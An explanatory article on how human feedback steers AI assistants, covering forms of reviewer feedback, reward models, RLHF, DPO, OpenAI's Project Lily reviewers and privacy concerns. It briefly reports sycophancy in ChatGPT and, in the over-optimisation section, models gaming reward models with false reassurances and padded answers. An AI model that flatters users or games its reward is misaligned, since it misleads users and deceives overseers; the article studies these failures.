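# Human feedback on reviewed examples as a way to steer AI products

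## How reviewed examples steer an AI product

Companies that offer AI assistants shape how those assistants answer by having people review samples of the answers. These reviewers, whom some companies call raters, labellers or annotators, judge each sample against a written guideline, and the company uses their judgements to change the product. A reviewed example consists of an input, the output or outputs the system produced in reply, and the reviewer's judgement.

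Companies need such a method because nobody writes an assistant's behaviour down line by line. A product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT relies on a language model, a program that produces text one word (or piece of a word) at a time by predicting what comes next. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains the training with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." The model's completions are largely random at first. Over millions of sentences, training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model, called its weights, until "right", "around" and "back" become likely endings. The model keeps no copies of the sentences. Because several endings are plausible, it can give different answers to the same question.

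Developers call this stage pre-training, and it produces a fluent model that is not yet much of an assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a paper on a close relative of ChatGPT, that predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. For example, a web page that opens with one customer's complaint may well continue with another complaint rather than a helpful reply. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Some of that data comes from reviewers' judgements.

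Customers interact with more than the model, though. The company gives the model written instructions before the conversation, connects tools that let it look up an order or issue a refund, and often adds filters. When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it used a separate filter to warn about or block some unsafe content, and expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) listed custom instructions, memory, monitoring and policy enforcement among the parts of a product beyond the model.

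When an AI product gives a bad answer, the fault may lie outside the model. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a live customer-service agent for a food-delivery business in seven regions. Its written procedures, tools and prompts change constantly, so a reply that is correct under one procedure can be wrong under the next. They trace each failure to its cause before retraining anything, because they argue that training may otherwise push the model to compensate for a broken tool or a badly written procedure.

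### The loop

*MemAlign*, an article by the data-software company Databricks presenting a feedback tool, gives an example of what a human reviewer can add. A customer writes that they have been charged twice for this month's subscription and that this is really frustrating. The assistant replies that there are two charges because the customer updated their payment method, and that one will reverse automatically within five to seven business days. An AI grader, a model that scores outputs in place of a person, passes the reply because it answers the question, explains the cause and gives a timeline. A human expert fails it because, although the facts are right, it is too cold and transactional. The expert wants the reply to open with reassurance, such as "Sorry for the confusion", and close in a more supportive tone.

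Jiang and colleagues found that the leading commercial model they set out to replace generally followed the right procedures but could sound formulaic, especially with frustrated customers.

One expert's verdict on one reply changes nothing by itself. Turning it into a different product takes five steps.

1. The company samples outputs. A product with many users supplies its own: according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. A new product has no such supply, and Ouyang and colleagues at first had their labellers invent the requests. Even with plenty of traffic somebody has to choose what to draw. In an early snapshot of the food-delivery data, a single type of problem made up 37.8% of conversations, so a plain random sample would have shown rather little of the rare ones.
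2. Reviewers read the sample against the guideline. If the guideline for billing questions asks for an acknowledgement of the customer's frustration, the reply about the double charge fails. If it asks only for accuracy, the same reply passes.
3. They record the judgement in a form that the company can use later, such as a score, a choice between two replies, or a comment like the expert's.
4. Developers update the product. They may fine-tune the model, often with the help of a reward model (a second model that predicts how reviewers would score a new output). They may also leave the weights alone and put the reviewers' comments into the product's instructions or memory.
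5. The company samples again, this time from the updated product, and reviewers look at what has changed.

The fifth step matters because, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, models differ in how they phrase things, so judgements help training most when they concern outputs from the current family of models. Once the assistant has stopped being curt, more judgements of curt replies do little to improve it. Companies therefore buy judgements in batches. A typical contract, as Lambert describes it, runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Meta's developers collected judgements in 14 stages for Llama 2.

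A feedback loop can also run with few people. In the food-delivery system, an outside frontier model inspects conversations around the clock, finds the first wrong decision in each failed one and drafts a repair, while people handle some of the unclear cases and approve each release. Before the loop started, Jiang and colleagues trained their model on past conversations alone, and it produced more confirmed failures than the same model without that training. Five rounds of the loop then cut the rate of bad cases from 6.42% to 1.97%. Those rates come from the team's own inspection system, so customer satisfaction is perhaps better evidence. It rose from 4.6 percentage points below the old commercial model's level to 1.7 points above it in the latest period.

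### OpenAI's account of 2023

OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT in November 2022 mentioned in technical language that trainers had ranked alternative replies over several rounds. Users then began sharing answers they considered politically biased or offensive. On 16 February 2023 the company responded with *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, which explained to ordinary readers what reviewers did and the guidelines they followed. It described the process as more like training a dog than ordinary programming.

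In that account, the model is pre-trained and then fine-tuned. During fine-tuning, reviewers "review and rate possible model outputs for a range of example inputs". They follow guidelines that OpenAI wrote around a few categories, since it could not predict everything users would type. Some of the guidance was narrow ("do not complete requests for illegal content") and some was very broad ("avoid taking a position on controversial topics"). Reviewers could ask what the guidance meant at weekly meetings. Once in use, the model generalises from the collected ratings to answer inputs that no reviewer saw.

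The method depends almost entirely on how the model generalises from the reviewed examples. Developers hope that an expert's verdict on a reply about a double charge will also improve the reply to a customer whose parcel is late. The model might learn to reassure people who are upset, or it might learn to open every message with an apology, even when nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that fine-tuning sometimes fell short of both OpenAI's intent and the user's. In 2026 it still warned that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways in new situations.

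Alongside the post, OpenAI released the part of its guidelines that dealt with political and controversial topics. *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023), a report for Fortune, describes some of the examples. ChatGPT could argue for using more fossil fuels if a user asked it to. If a user asked for an argument in favour of genocide or terrorist attacks, it should not argue in its own voice, but should describe the arguments of historical people and movements. The guidelines were dated July 2022, some months before the launch, and OpenAI revised them in December based on what it learned from the launch.

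All of this describes the practice of early 2023. The guidelines now have a successor of sorts in the Model Spec, a public document on how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI meant the first draft, *Model Spec* (2024), as guidelines for researchers and data labellers, though it was also working on ways for models to learn from the document directly. By March 2026 OpenAI was writing that different kinds of behaviour often need different training techniques. In October 2026 it rebuilt the document around five values, and CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* that the company admitted its current models did not yet fully reflect them. Contractors were still rating and critiquing real ChatGPT replies in 2026, as Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the latest models' training rests on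 people's judgements and how much on judgements by other models.

### Rules, approvals and tests

OpenAI addressed the guidelines to reviewers, and by its account the guidelines shaped the model through the reviewers' ratings. Kopytoff wrote that they showed how chatbots "are programmed to respond", which blurs the difference between this process and programming the responses directly.

By contrast, *Trace2Policy* (2026) documents a deployed system whose decisions are made by the program itself. Roughly 600 lines of Python hold the rules, under which, for example, certain codes combined with faulty packaging or documents lead to rejection. A language model is included as a fallback but is dormant. Human auditors check every case, and five or more errors with the same root cause trigger a revision, which typically changes one or two rules. People's judgements shape this system too, by changing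 text that anyone on the team can read, with effects the team can trace.

A support company could handle part of the double charge in this way, with a rule that reverses the second payment whenever a change of payment method has produced two. Coldness is harder. A rule might put "Sorry for the confusion" in front of every billing reply, and then it would greet the customer who only wanted a copy of an invoice. (A line in the product's instructions that asks for warmth falls somewhere in between. Somebody writes it down, but how the model responds to it is still learned behaviour.)

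Approving a single action is different from giving feedback that changes the system. Suppose the assistant can issue refunds, and a supervisor has to click a button before any money moves. The click protects that customer, but the assistant will keep making the same mistakes unless somebody records the supervisor's decision and uses it to change the system. One person often does both at one sitting, which may be why people confuse them. *Autoresearch for Marketplace Catalogs* (2026) describes an automated system that writes catalogues of tags and questions for 132 occupations, such as automotive detailing. A person must approve each catalogue before it goes live. Reviewers also rename tags, delete entries and type objections into a shared spreadsheet. Their unresolved comments serve as feedback because the system collects them in a file that its text-generating and editing components read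 on the next run.

Reviewers may be unable to tell whether their feedback will change a product or only test it. ChatGPT, for example, has at times shown users two answers and asked which they prefer. Lambert notes that companies may train future models on such choices or only use them to compare existing models, and users can't tell which from the screen. Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers judge outputs for training, and later rate the finished models on requests from customers whose data was not used in training.

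Jiang and colleagues use separate sources for the failures they learn from and the cases they test on, and never mix the two. If the conversation about the double charge was used in training, a warm reply to that same conversation afterwards is weak evidence that the assistant will treat other customers well. The developers need to test it on a conversation with an annoyed customer that was not in the training data.

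## What reviewers look at, and what they hand back

The expert who failed the reply about the double charge gave a verdict and a reason. Most reviewers have less freedom in how they respond, because the company decides beforehand what form their judgement takes. That decision limits what developers can learn from an hour of reviewing.

### Forms of feedback

In a **demonstration**, the reviewer writes the reply the assistant should have given. For the customer with two charges, the expert might write, "Sorry for the confusion. The second charge appeared because you changed your payment method, and it will reverse within five to seven business days. Do write back if it hasn't." Developers then train the model to produce replies like that one. Ouyang and colleagues started this way, then had labellers judge the model's own replies. A demonstration doesn't mark which parts of the reply matter,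 so the model could pick up the apology, the length or the habit of naming a number of days. Writing replies is also slow, and the reviewer has to write a better one than the model can, which is harder now than in 2022.

A **correction** is the model's reply as edited by the reviewer. The reviewer might add an apology at the top, soften the last sentence and leave the explanation alone. Developers can see from the edits where the fault lay and know that the reviewer prefers the edited reply to the original. But people who edit a draft tend to keep its structure, so a reviewer correcting a six-sentence reply may never arrive at the two-sentence reply that would have been best.

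A **rating** is a score for a single reply on a fixed scale, such as 3 out of 7 for the curt reply. It's quick to give, but it depends on reviewers agreeing on what a 3 means. Two reviewers who both find the reply accurate but cold may still give it different scores, such as 3 and 5.

A **comparison** avoids that problem, because the reviewer only has to say which of two replies to the same message is better. Suppose the assistant drafts both the curt reply and a warm one that gives the same facts after an apology, and the expert picks the warm one. But a comparison produces a winner even when both replies are bad, so developers can't tell from it whether the winner was good enough to send.

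A **ranking** puts several replies in order. A reviewer might rank the warm and curt replies alongside an evasive one, which only links to the billing help page, and a reckless one, which apologises nicely and promises the money back tonight. Someone who knows the billing system would probably rank them warm, curt, evasive and reckless, from best to worst. A reviewer who doesn't know that reversals take five to seven business days might well put the reckless reply first.

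A **comment** is feedback in ordinary words, such as "too cold, open with some reassurance" or "never promise a refund date that the system can't guarantee".

Users also give feedback, often without thinking of it as reviewing, when they press thumbs up or thumbs down, or accept or reject the assistant's suggestions. In a support centre where the assistant drafts replies for human staff, an agent accepts a draft by sending it unchanged, rejects it by deleting it, and corrects it by rewriting half of it. These signals cost the company very little and come from the people the product is for, but they are hard to interpret. A thumbs down from the customer with two charges could mean that the reply was cold, that five to seven days is too long, or that the customer is angry about the bill, and the customer had no guideline explaining what the button was for. Users may also rate replies that please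 them above replies that help them, and OpenAI partly blamed its use of thumbs data for a period of sycophancy in ChatGPT in 2025.

If someone who has opted out of training gives a reply a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation.

### How much each form can carry

Information theory can set an upper limit on how much information each form of feedback carries. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely, and a choice among *n* equally likely answers carries log₂ *n* bits. For instance, four replies can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so a ranking of them carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits.

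| What the person gives | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or thumbs down | 2 | 1 bit |
| Comparison of two replies | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choice of the best of four replies | 4 | 2 bits |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 7 | 2.8 bits |
| Ranking of four replies | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| A separate 1 to 7 rating for each of four replies | 2,401 | 11.2 bits |

Real feedback falls short of these figures because some answers are more common than others. If reviewers use only 5 and 6 on the seven-point scale, equally often, each rating carries one bit. If the warm reply beats the curt one nine times out of ten, each further such comparison carries a little under half a bit on average, because developers could usually have guessed the result.

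A ranking of four replies contains six pairwise comparisons but only 4.6 bits of information, because some comparisons follow from others. If a reviewer ranks a warm reply above a curt one and the curt one above an evasive one, the warm reply must also rank above the evasive one.

On these numbers, four ratings can carry more than twice as much information as a ranking of the same four replies, and the reviewer reads the same amount of text either way. But part of that information is about the reviewer. A reviewer's strictness affects every score they give, so developers have to separate it from the quality of the replies. A ranking leaves the strictness out, because a harsh reviewer and a lenient one can put the replies in the same order. This may be one reason OpenAI had its trainers rank replies when it built ChatGPT.

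Comments can carry much more information. Suppose a comment names one of a hundred equally likely faults and says which of the reply's five sentences contains it. That picks out one of 500 possibilities, or about 9 bits, in perhaps six words. The Databricks expert also supplied the wording of the missing reassurance. Demonstrations and corrections share this advantage because they are also text, but a comment can also state a reason. Developers might eventually work out from a hundred comparisons in which the warm reply wins that reviewers like an apology when the customer is upset, whereas an expert can write that down.

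Companies don't collect only comments because the usual training methods need a number to push up or an example to imitate, and a comment like "too cold" is neither. A person or model has to convert it into a score, a rewritten reply or an instruction, and guess whether it applies to this customer, all billing complaints, or everything the assistant writes. Comments are also hard to combine. Developers can average a 3 and a 5, but if one reviewer writes "too cold" and another writes "too wordy", they have to decide whether the two disagree, since a short reply can be warm. Measuring how often two reviewers agree on the same example is also harder with comments than with scores or choices, because the company first has to work out whether differently worded remarks mean the same thing.

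### Project Lily

The most detailed public account of this work at a leading AI company is 404 Media's reporting on Project Lily, OpenAI's internal name for a programme in which contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the replies. The reporting draws on leaked internal documents, real prompts and conversations with contractors. OpenAI hires hundreds of these contractors, whom it calls prompt reviewers. A firm called Crossing Hurdles recruits some of them, and Mercor, which supplies people for AI training, handles their pay. One contractor in North America told 404 Media that the work paid more than $50 an hour.

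Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an Italian account of the same documents, describes the steps. A reviewer opens a dashboard, picks a task and reads a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation around it. The prompt often comes with a "user memories summary" of what the user has used ChatGPT for before, which may include roughly where the person lives. The reviewer writes one sentence on what the user was trying to achieve, then reads four replies from ChatGPT. The reviewer has to point out at least three elements that match or break the behaviour OpenAI wants, score every reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve), and finish with a written justification.

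One task therefore yields several forms of feedback. The four scores can carry up to 11.2 bits in total, and they also rank the replies, except where two tie. The marked elements link a judgement to particular features of a reply, much as a correction would, and the justification is a comment.

The one-sentence summary of the user's aim may be among the most useful things the reviewer produces. For the customer with two charges, one reviewer might write that the customer wants the money back, and another that the customer wants to know whether something has gone wrong with the account. They could then score the same four replies quite differently even if they agree about what makes a good reply. The summaries let developers see that the two reviewers understood the customer's aim differently.

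Under the documents' guidelines, reviewers mark down sycophancy, patronising tones, too many emojis and "AI-speak", and favour restrained, professional language. ChatGPT should also stop presenting itself as a person. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, it may say "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". In the running example, an assistant that has learned to sound warm could easily tell the customer that it knows how frustrating a double charge is. Under these rules, it should acknowledge the frustration without claiming to have experienced it.

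The contractor who described the pay called the work very rote and said that the guidelines change often and have at times contradicted each other. This is one person's account, but it is plausible. If one rule asked for restraint and another for reassurance, two careful reviewers could score "Sorry for the confusion" differently, depending on which rule each had read last. Frequent changes could also make scores inconsistent over time. If OpenAI tightened its rule on emojis in the middle of a month, the same reviewer could give the same reply a 6 in the first week and a 4 in the last.

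Project Lily's reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise check whether a reply is true. They pay closer attention to medical, legal and financial replies that give no sources, but checking for sources is easier than checking whether a reply is right. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team must grade accuracy, which seems likely. Separate staff look for signs that a user may be about to hurt someone.

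The reckless reply that promises the money back tonight is polite, brief and free of emojis. A Lily reviewer can't check the company's billing system and isn't told to try, so the reply could get a 6 or a 7. Training on those scores alone wouldn't discourage the false promise, and might even encourage it, because good news is pleasant to read. Scores for tone are safe to use only alongside separate feedback on facts, and the published accounts don't describe how OpenAI combines the two.

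The reviewers are strangers reading private conversations. People use ChatGPT as a therapist or confidant, and in some of the chats Cox describes, users had asked it to keep the contents confidential. OpenAI told 404 Media that reviewers see no usernames and that a model called Privacy Filter first removes names, addresses, emails and phone numbers, but it admitted that the filter can miss unusual identifying details, particularly in shorter conversations. OpenAI's launch page for the filter warns that it "is not an anonymization tool". The public version caught 98% of the personal details in a standard test, but it looks for only eight kinds of item, such as names, account numbers and passwords, and a rare illness or a recognisable family quarrel fits none of them. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI had told users that contractors might read their chats, the company gave no direct answer,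 and after publication pointed to a web page. OpenAI's current help page on consumer data lists improving models among the reasons staff and outside service providers may open chats, unless the user has opted out. This use is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro plans, and opting out does not cover earlier conversations. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, after removing account identifiers. It said it does so only for users who have switched on a setting called "Help improve our AI models", although Punto Informatico describes the setting as one that users must switch off. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites a European Court of Justice ruling of September 2025, under which a company must inform people before it passes their data on, whether or not the recipient could identify them. Two days after the first report,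 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, according to *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* (Konnath, 2026).

### Reviewing at other companies

Reviewers of Google's AI products appear to work under harder conditions than Project Lily's, for less money. In September 2025 the Guardian reported on the raters who check Google's Gemini chatbot and its AI summaries of search results. Many worked for GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned outsourcing company, which paid general raters from $16 an hour and specialists from $21. They told the newspaper that the time for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15 or less, and that they sometimes had to judge answers on medical subjects they knew little about. Unlike Lily's reviewers, they did check facts, the part of the job most likely to suffer when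 time is short. Google replied that the ratings were one of many measures of how well its systems work and did not directly affect its models. By that account, Google's raters mainly test the product, whereas OpenAI uses Lily's reviewers to change it.

In the same month, Inc. magazine reported on safety guidelines from Surge AI, which sells human feedback to AI developers. The guidelines covered what a chatbot should and shouldn't write on sensitive subjects. A reviewer can apply such rules with a yes or a no because they separate permitted replies from forbidden ones. Project Lily's rules on tone are a matter of degree, so a seven-point scale makes more sense for them.

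Meta has taken a different position on personal details. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company limits what personal information its contractors see, but that those on personalisation projects may have access to some of it. A reviewer can't judge whether a reply suits a particular user while knowing nothing about them, so this exception is hard to avoid. OpenAI's memory summaries presumably exist for a similar reason. If the summary mentions that the customer changed cards last week, a reply that explains the double charge by the new card deserves a better score than one that asks whether anything has changed recently. The drawback is that more companies end up with personal details. Meta stopped working with Mercor in April 2026 after a data breach there, though Cox found no connection between the breach and OpenAI's use of the firm.

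Contractors also face rules about using AI in their work. Mercor lets them use a language model to fix their grammar and lightly adjust their tone, but not to judge the quality of replies, because companies are paying for human judgement. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that some contractors have lost their jobs for breaking this rule. Internal rules for OpenAI-related work are stricter in one respect. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes a guideline that forbids people who audit other contractors' work to use even Grammarly or AI translation when they write feedback.

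According to a document mentioned in the same article, some projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. It is hard to see how that many people could settle questions at weekly meetings, as OpenAI's reviewers could in 2023, so they have to rely mostly on the written guideline and the auditors instead.

### Public principles and reviewers' guidelines

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec but keeps guidelines like Project Lily's internal. The internal guidelines have to be more precise. A public document can state that an assistant should be honest and care about the person it is talking to, and most readers will agree. A reviewer scoring four replies about a double charge also needs to know whether to deduct one point or three for a missing apology, whether a single emoji matters, and whether a true but curt reply should score above a warm one that doesn't mention how long the reversal takes.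 If the guidelines don't answer these questions, reviewers will answer them for themselves.

The connection between the Model Spec and the reviewers' internal rules is partly public. The Spec has been written partly for reviewers since its first draft. It has included an instruction against sycophancy since early 2025, and Project Lily's reviewers mark replies down for it. On this point at least, the internal rules seem to implement the public ones.

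OpenAI has not made clear whether Lily's reviewers read the Model Spec itself, a shortened version, or guidelines that another team writes with the Spec in mind. It is also not known which a reviewer should follow when the Spec and the guidelines conflict. OpenAI issues the Spec in dated versions, while the contractor who spoke to 404 Media described guidelines that shift frequently, so the guidelines must sometimes change when the Spec doesn't. It is not public whether they changed when OpenAI rebuilt the Spec in October 2026.

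Suppose ChatGPT answers a billing complaint in a way that the Model Spec rules out. The reviewers' guideline may have departed from the Spec, the reviewers may have misapplied the guideline, or the model may have learned the wrong lesson from correct scores. A customer who wanted to know why would see the same answer in all three cases. OpenAI's 2023 release of its guidelines on political topics let outsiders examine the first possibility for one subject. Readers of the current Model Spec have no comparable document from Project Lily.

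## How feedback changes a product's behaviour

Training the model on reviewers' judgements can affect every reply it writes afterwards, while stored feedback affects a reply only when the system includes the relevant comments in the model's input. Some products use both methods.

### Imitating demonstrations

Training on a demonstration works much like pre-training, except that somebody wrote the text for the purpose. Developers show the model the customer's message and then the expert's reply, one word at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next word a probability. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the word the expert wrote, and is usually minus the natural logarithm of that word's probability. If the model gives "Sorry", the first word of the reply about the double charge, a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0. Training makes small changes to the weights to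 lower the loss, which falls to 0.69 when the probability of "Sorry" reaches 0.5.

Ouyang and colleagues trained a model on demonstrations for about 13,000 requests. Their labellers preferred its outputs to those of the original model, even when the original was given a carefully written prompt containing examples.

Imitation only shows the model what to write. The expert's warm reply doesn't show that a curt one would have been bad, or that promising the money back tonight would have been much worse. Comparisons supply that information, and they are also easier to give. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

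### Reward models

To train a product on comparisons, developers often start by building a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model, changed so that it takes a customer's message and a reply and outputs a single number instead of the next word. A higher number means the model predicts that reviewers would like the reply better.

Reviewers supply choices and never the numbers themselves, so developers need a rule that connects the two. The standard rule comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a general method for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives reply A the score rA and reply B the score rB, then

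P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Suppose the reward model gives the warm reply (A) a score of 1.2 and the curt reply (B) a score of 0.2. The difference is 1 and exp(−1) is 0.37, so the model predicts that a reviewer would pick the warm reply with probability 1/1.37, or 0.73. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reviewer's choice. If the reviewer chose the warm reply, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the reviewer chose the curt reply, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31.

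Training then adjusts the scores. When a reviewer chooses the warm reply, training pushes the two scores further apart, and when the reviewer chooses the curt reply, it pushes them together. The strength of the push equals the probability the model had given to the reply that wasn't chosen, so it is 0.27 for the warm reply and 0.73 for the curt reply, which was the less likely choice.

This rule depends only on the difference between scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same 0.73, which let Ouyang and colleagues shift the whole scale until their labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. The rule also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. If the curt reply also scores 1 point above the evasive one, the warm reply scores 2 points above the evasive one, and the predicted probability that a reviewer prefers the warm reply is 0.88. The rule assumes that every reply has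 a place on one scale, so it cannot represent a reviewer who prefers warm to curt, curt to evasive and evasive to warm.

The rule requires only the reviewer's choice between the two replies. Lambert notes that in some early work reviewers used an eight-point scale to rate how strongly they preferred one reply to the other, and developers reduced each rating to a simple choice before training the reward model.

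Rankings fit the rule once they are split into pairs. The labellers working for Ouyang and colleagues ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 requests, and a ranking of nine replies gives 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the model trained on each reply many times and began to overfit, memorising its training examples instead of learning a general pattern. Processing all the pairs from one request together fixed this. The reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose rankings they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labellers 69.6% of the time.

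### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

Developers can now use the reward model in place of the reviewers. The assistant writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and training adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Over many thousands of rounds, the assistant's habits shift towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 requests for which they had no human judgements. For example, nobody has to review a reply to a customer whose parcel is late if the reward model can score it sensibly.

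Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score when the assistant drifts from the model it started as. To calculate the penalty for a reply, they divide the reply's current probability by its probability under the starting model, take the logarithm, and multiply by a fixed strength. The average of that logarithm over the assistant's replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

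A simplified assistant has only two possible replies to the double charge. Before training, it sends the curt reply 80% of the time and the warm one 20%. The reward model scores them 0.2 and 1.2, as before, and the penalty has a strength of 1. Training raises the warm reply's share to about 40%. Its probability has then doubled, so its penalty is 0.7 and its net reward is 0.5. The curt reply has become rarer, which adds 0.3 to its reward and brings its net reward to 0.5 too. Because the two net rewards are equal, shifting the shares further would not raise the average.

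With a penalty strength of 0.5, the assistant would send the warm reply 65% of the time, and with 0.25, 93% of the time. Without a penalty it would send the warm reply every time, because any difference in score, however small, would be enough to make it always choose the higher-scoring reply.

Companies can also use a reward model without retraining the assistant. The assistant drafts several replies to each message, and the system sends the one the reward model scores highest. This method, called best-of-n sampling, makes each message more expensive to answer because the assistant writes several replies instead of one.

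### Direct preference optimisation

The balance in the two-reply example follows a general formula. At the optimum, a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(score / penalty strength). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) rearranges this formula to show that the score equals the penalty strength times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, plus a constant that is the same for every reply to that message. Any change in the assistant's probabilities therefore implies a set of scores, so a separate reward model is unnecessary.

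*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a training method built on this step. It puts the implied scores into the Bradley–Terry rule, where the constant cancels because only differences count, and then trains the assistant directly on the reviewers' comparisons. Before training, the two-reply assistant's probabilities haven't changed, so both implied scores are zero, the predicted chance that a reviewer picks the warm reply is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If a reviewer picks the warm reply, this single stage of training makes it more likely and the curt reply less likely. When the warm reply reaches 40%, the same balance as before, the implied scores differ by about 1, the predicted chance is 0.73, and the loss is about 0.32.

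The method is simpler to run than reinforcement learning. According to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, it set off a line of academic work after a short delay, during which people discovered that it needed surprisingly low learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights). But it learns only from replies that reviewers have compared. With no reward model to score new replies, developers can't run it on 31,000 unreviewed requests unless they find another source of judgements.

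The effect of feedback on a product can be easy to see. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert compares three open models before and after training on human feedback. The earlier versions tend to answer in a single block of prose. The later ones give the same facts but start with a definition and arrange the rest under headings and in numbered lists. Around 2023, critics dismissed such changes as "just style". Lambert disagrees, partly because readers value presentation and partly because the same stage of training also made some open models better at mathematics and coding.

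### Over-optimisation

Companies train against a reward model because having people judge the replies is too expensive. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that a person has to check a reply carefully to find out how helpful or accurate it is. The reward model predicts that person's verdict at a lower cost, and it is least reliable on replies unlike those it was trained on.

Suppose the assistant can also send the reckless reply, which promises the money back tonight. Before training, it does so 1% of the time. Reviewers have hardly ever seen this reply, but the reward model has learned that they like reassurance, so it scores the reply 2.2. An expert who knew the billing system would score it −1. The table shows the results of the formula above at several penalty strengths. The numbers are invented for illustration.

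| Penalty strength | Curt | Warm | Reckless | Average reward-model score | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79% | 20% | 1% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 56% | 39% | 5% | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 53% | 19% | 1.11 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 2% | 26% | 72% | 1.90 | −0.40 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.20 | −1.00 |

The reward model's score improves in every row, but real quality improves only at first, then falls far below where it started. This is over-optimisation, which means training so hard against a reward model that its scores rise while real quality falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

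Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised assistant gets better at what the reward model measures, even on new requests, so a developer who watches only the reward model's scores will think training is going well. Lambert lists signs that appear in the replies, including stock openings such as "Certainly!", hedging, repetition and excessive apology. In extreme cases a model may repeat a single word over and over.

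The first careful measurements came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge replies throughout training would have cost too much, so the team used a large "gold" reward model in place of human reviewers. They trained much smaller reward models on its judgements of 100,000 pairs of replies, trained assistants to score well on the small models, and then scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell while the small models' scores kept rising. The same thing happened with best-of-n sampling, where a small model picks the best of several replies. Larger reward models and more comparisons both softened the fall, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than guessing. A larger assistant gained less from the training but did not over-optimise any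 sooner.

Gao and colleagues considered several explanations for the fall in real quality. One is error in the reward model's scores. An assistant that picks the highest-scoring replies is partly selecting for errors that raise the score, and if the errors vary as much as real quality does, each extra point of score brings only half a point of real improvement. But under simple assumptions about the errors, this would slow the rise in real quality without reversing it. The team mainly attributes the fall to replies outside the range the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better among the reviewed examples, the reward model may score length itself, and the assistant will keep making its answers longer, well past what anyone wants to read. The team had seen assistants do this in other experiments.

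The experiment does not account for the possibility that real reviewers may misjudge what people want, because its gold model is correct by definition.

Direct preference optimisation drops the reward model but still has the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for real quality and found that the curve from Gao and colleagues also fitted this family of methods. Correcting for length in the training objective did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

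### Why developers need both the penalty and fresh reviews

The penalty keeps the assistant near the kinds of reply reviewers have seen. In the table, a strength of 1 gave most of the benefit before the reckless reply took over. According to Lambert, the penalty is the main tool developers use against over-optimisation in practice.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, though, a stronger penalty had the same effect on real quality as stopping the training earlier. It did not produce a better assistant at any given distance from the starting model. The team warned that this finding might depend heavily on their settings. If it holds generally, the penalty only limits how far training moves the assistant from the starting model.

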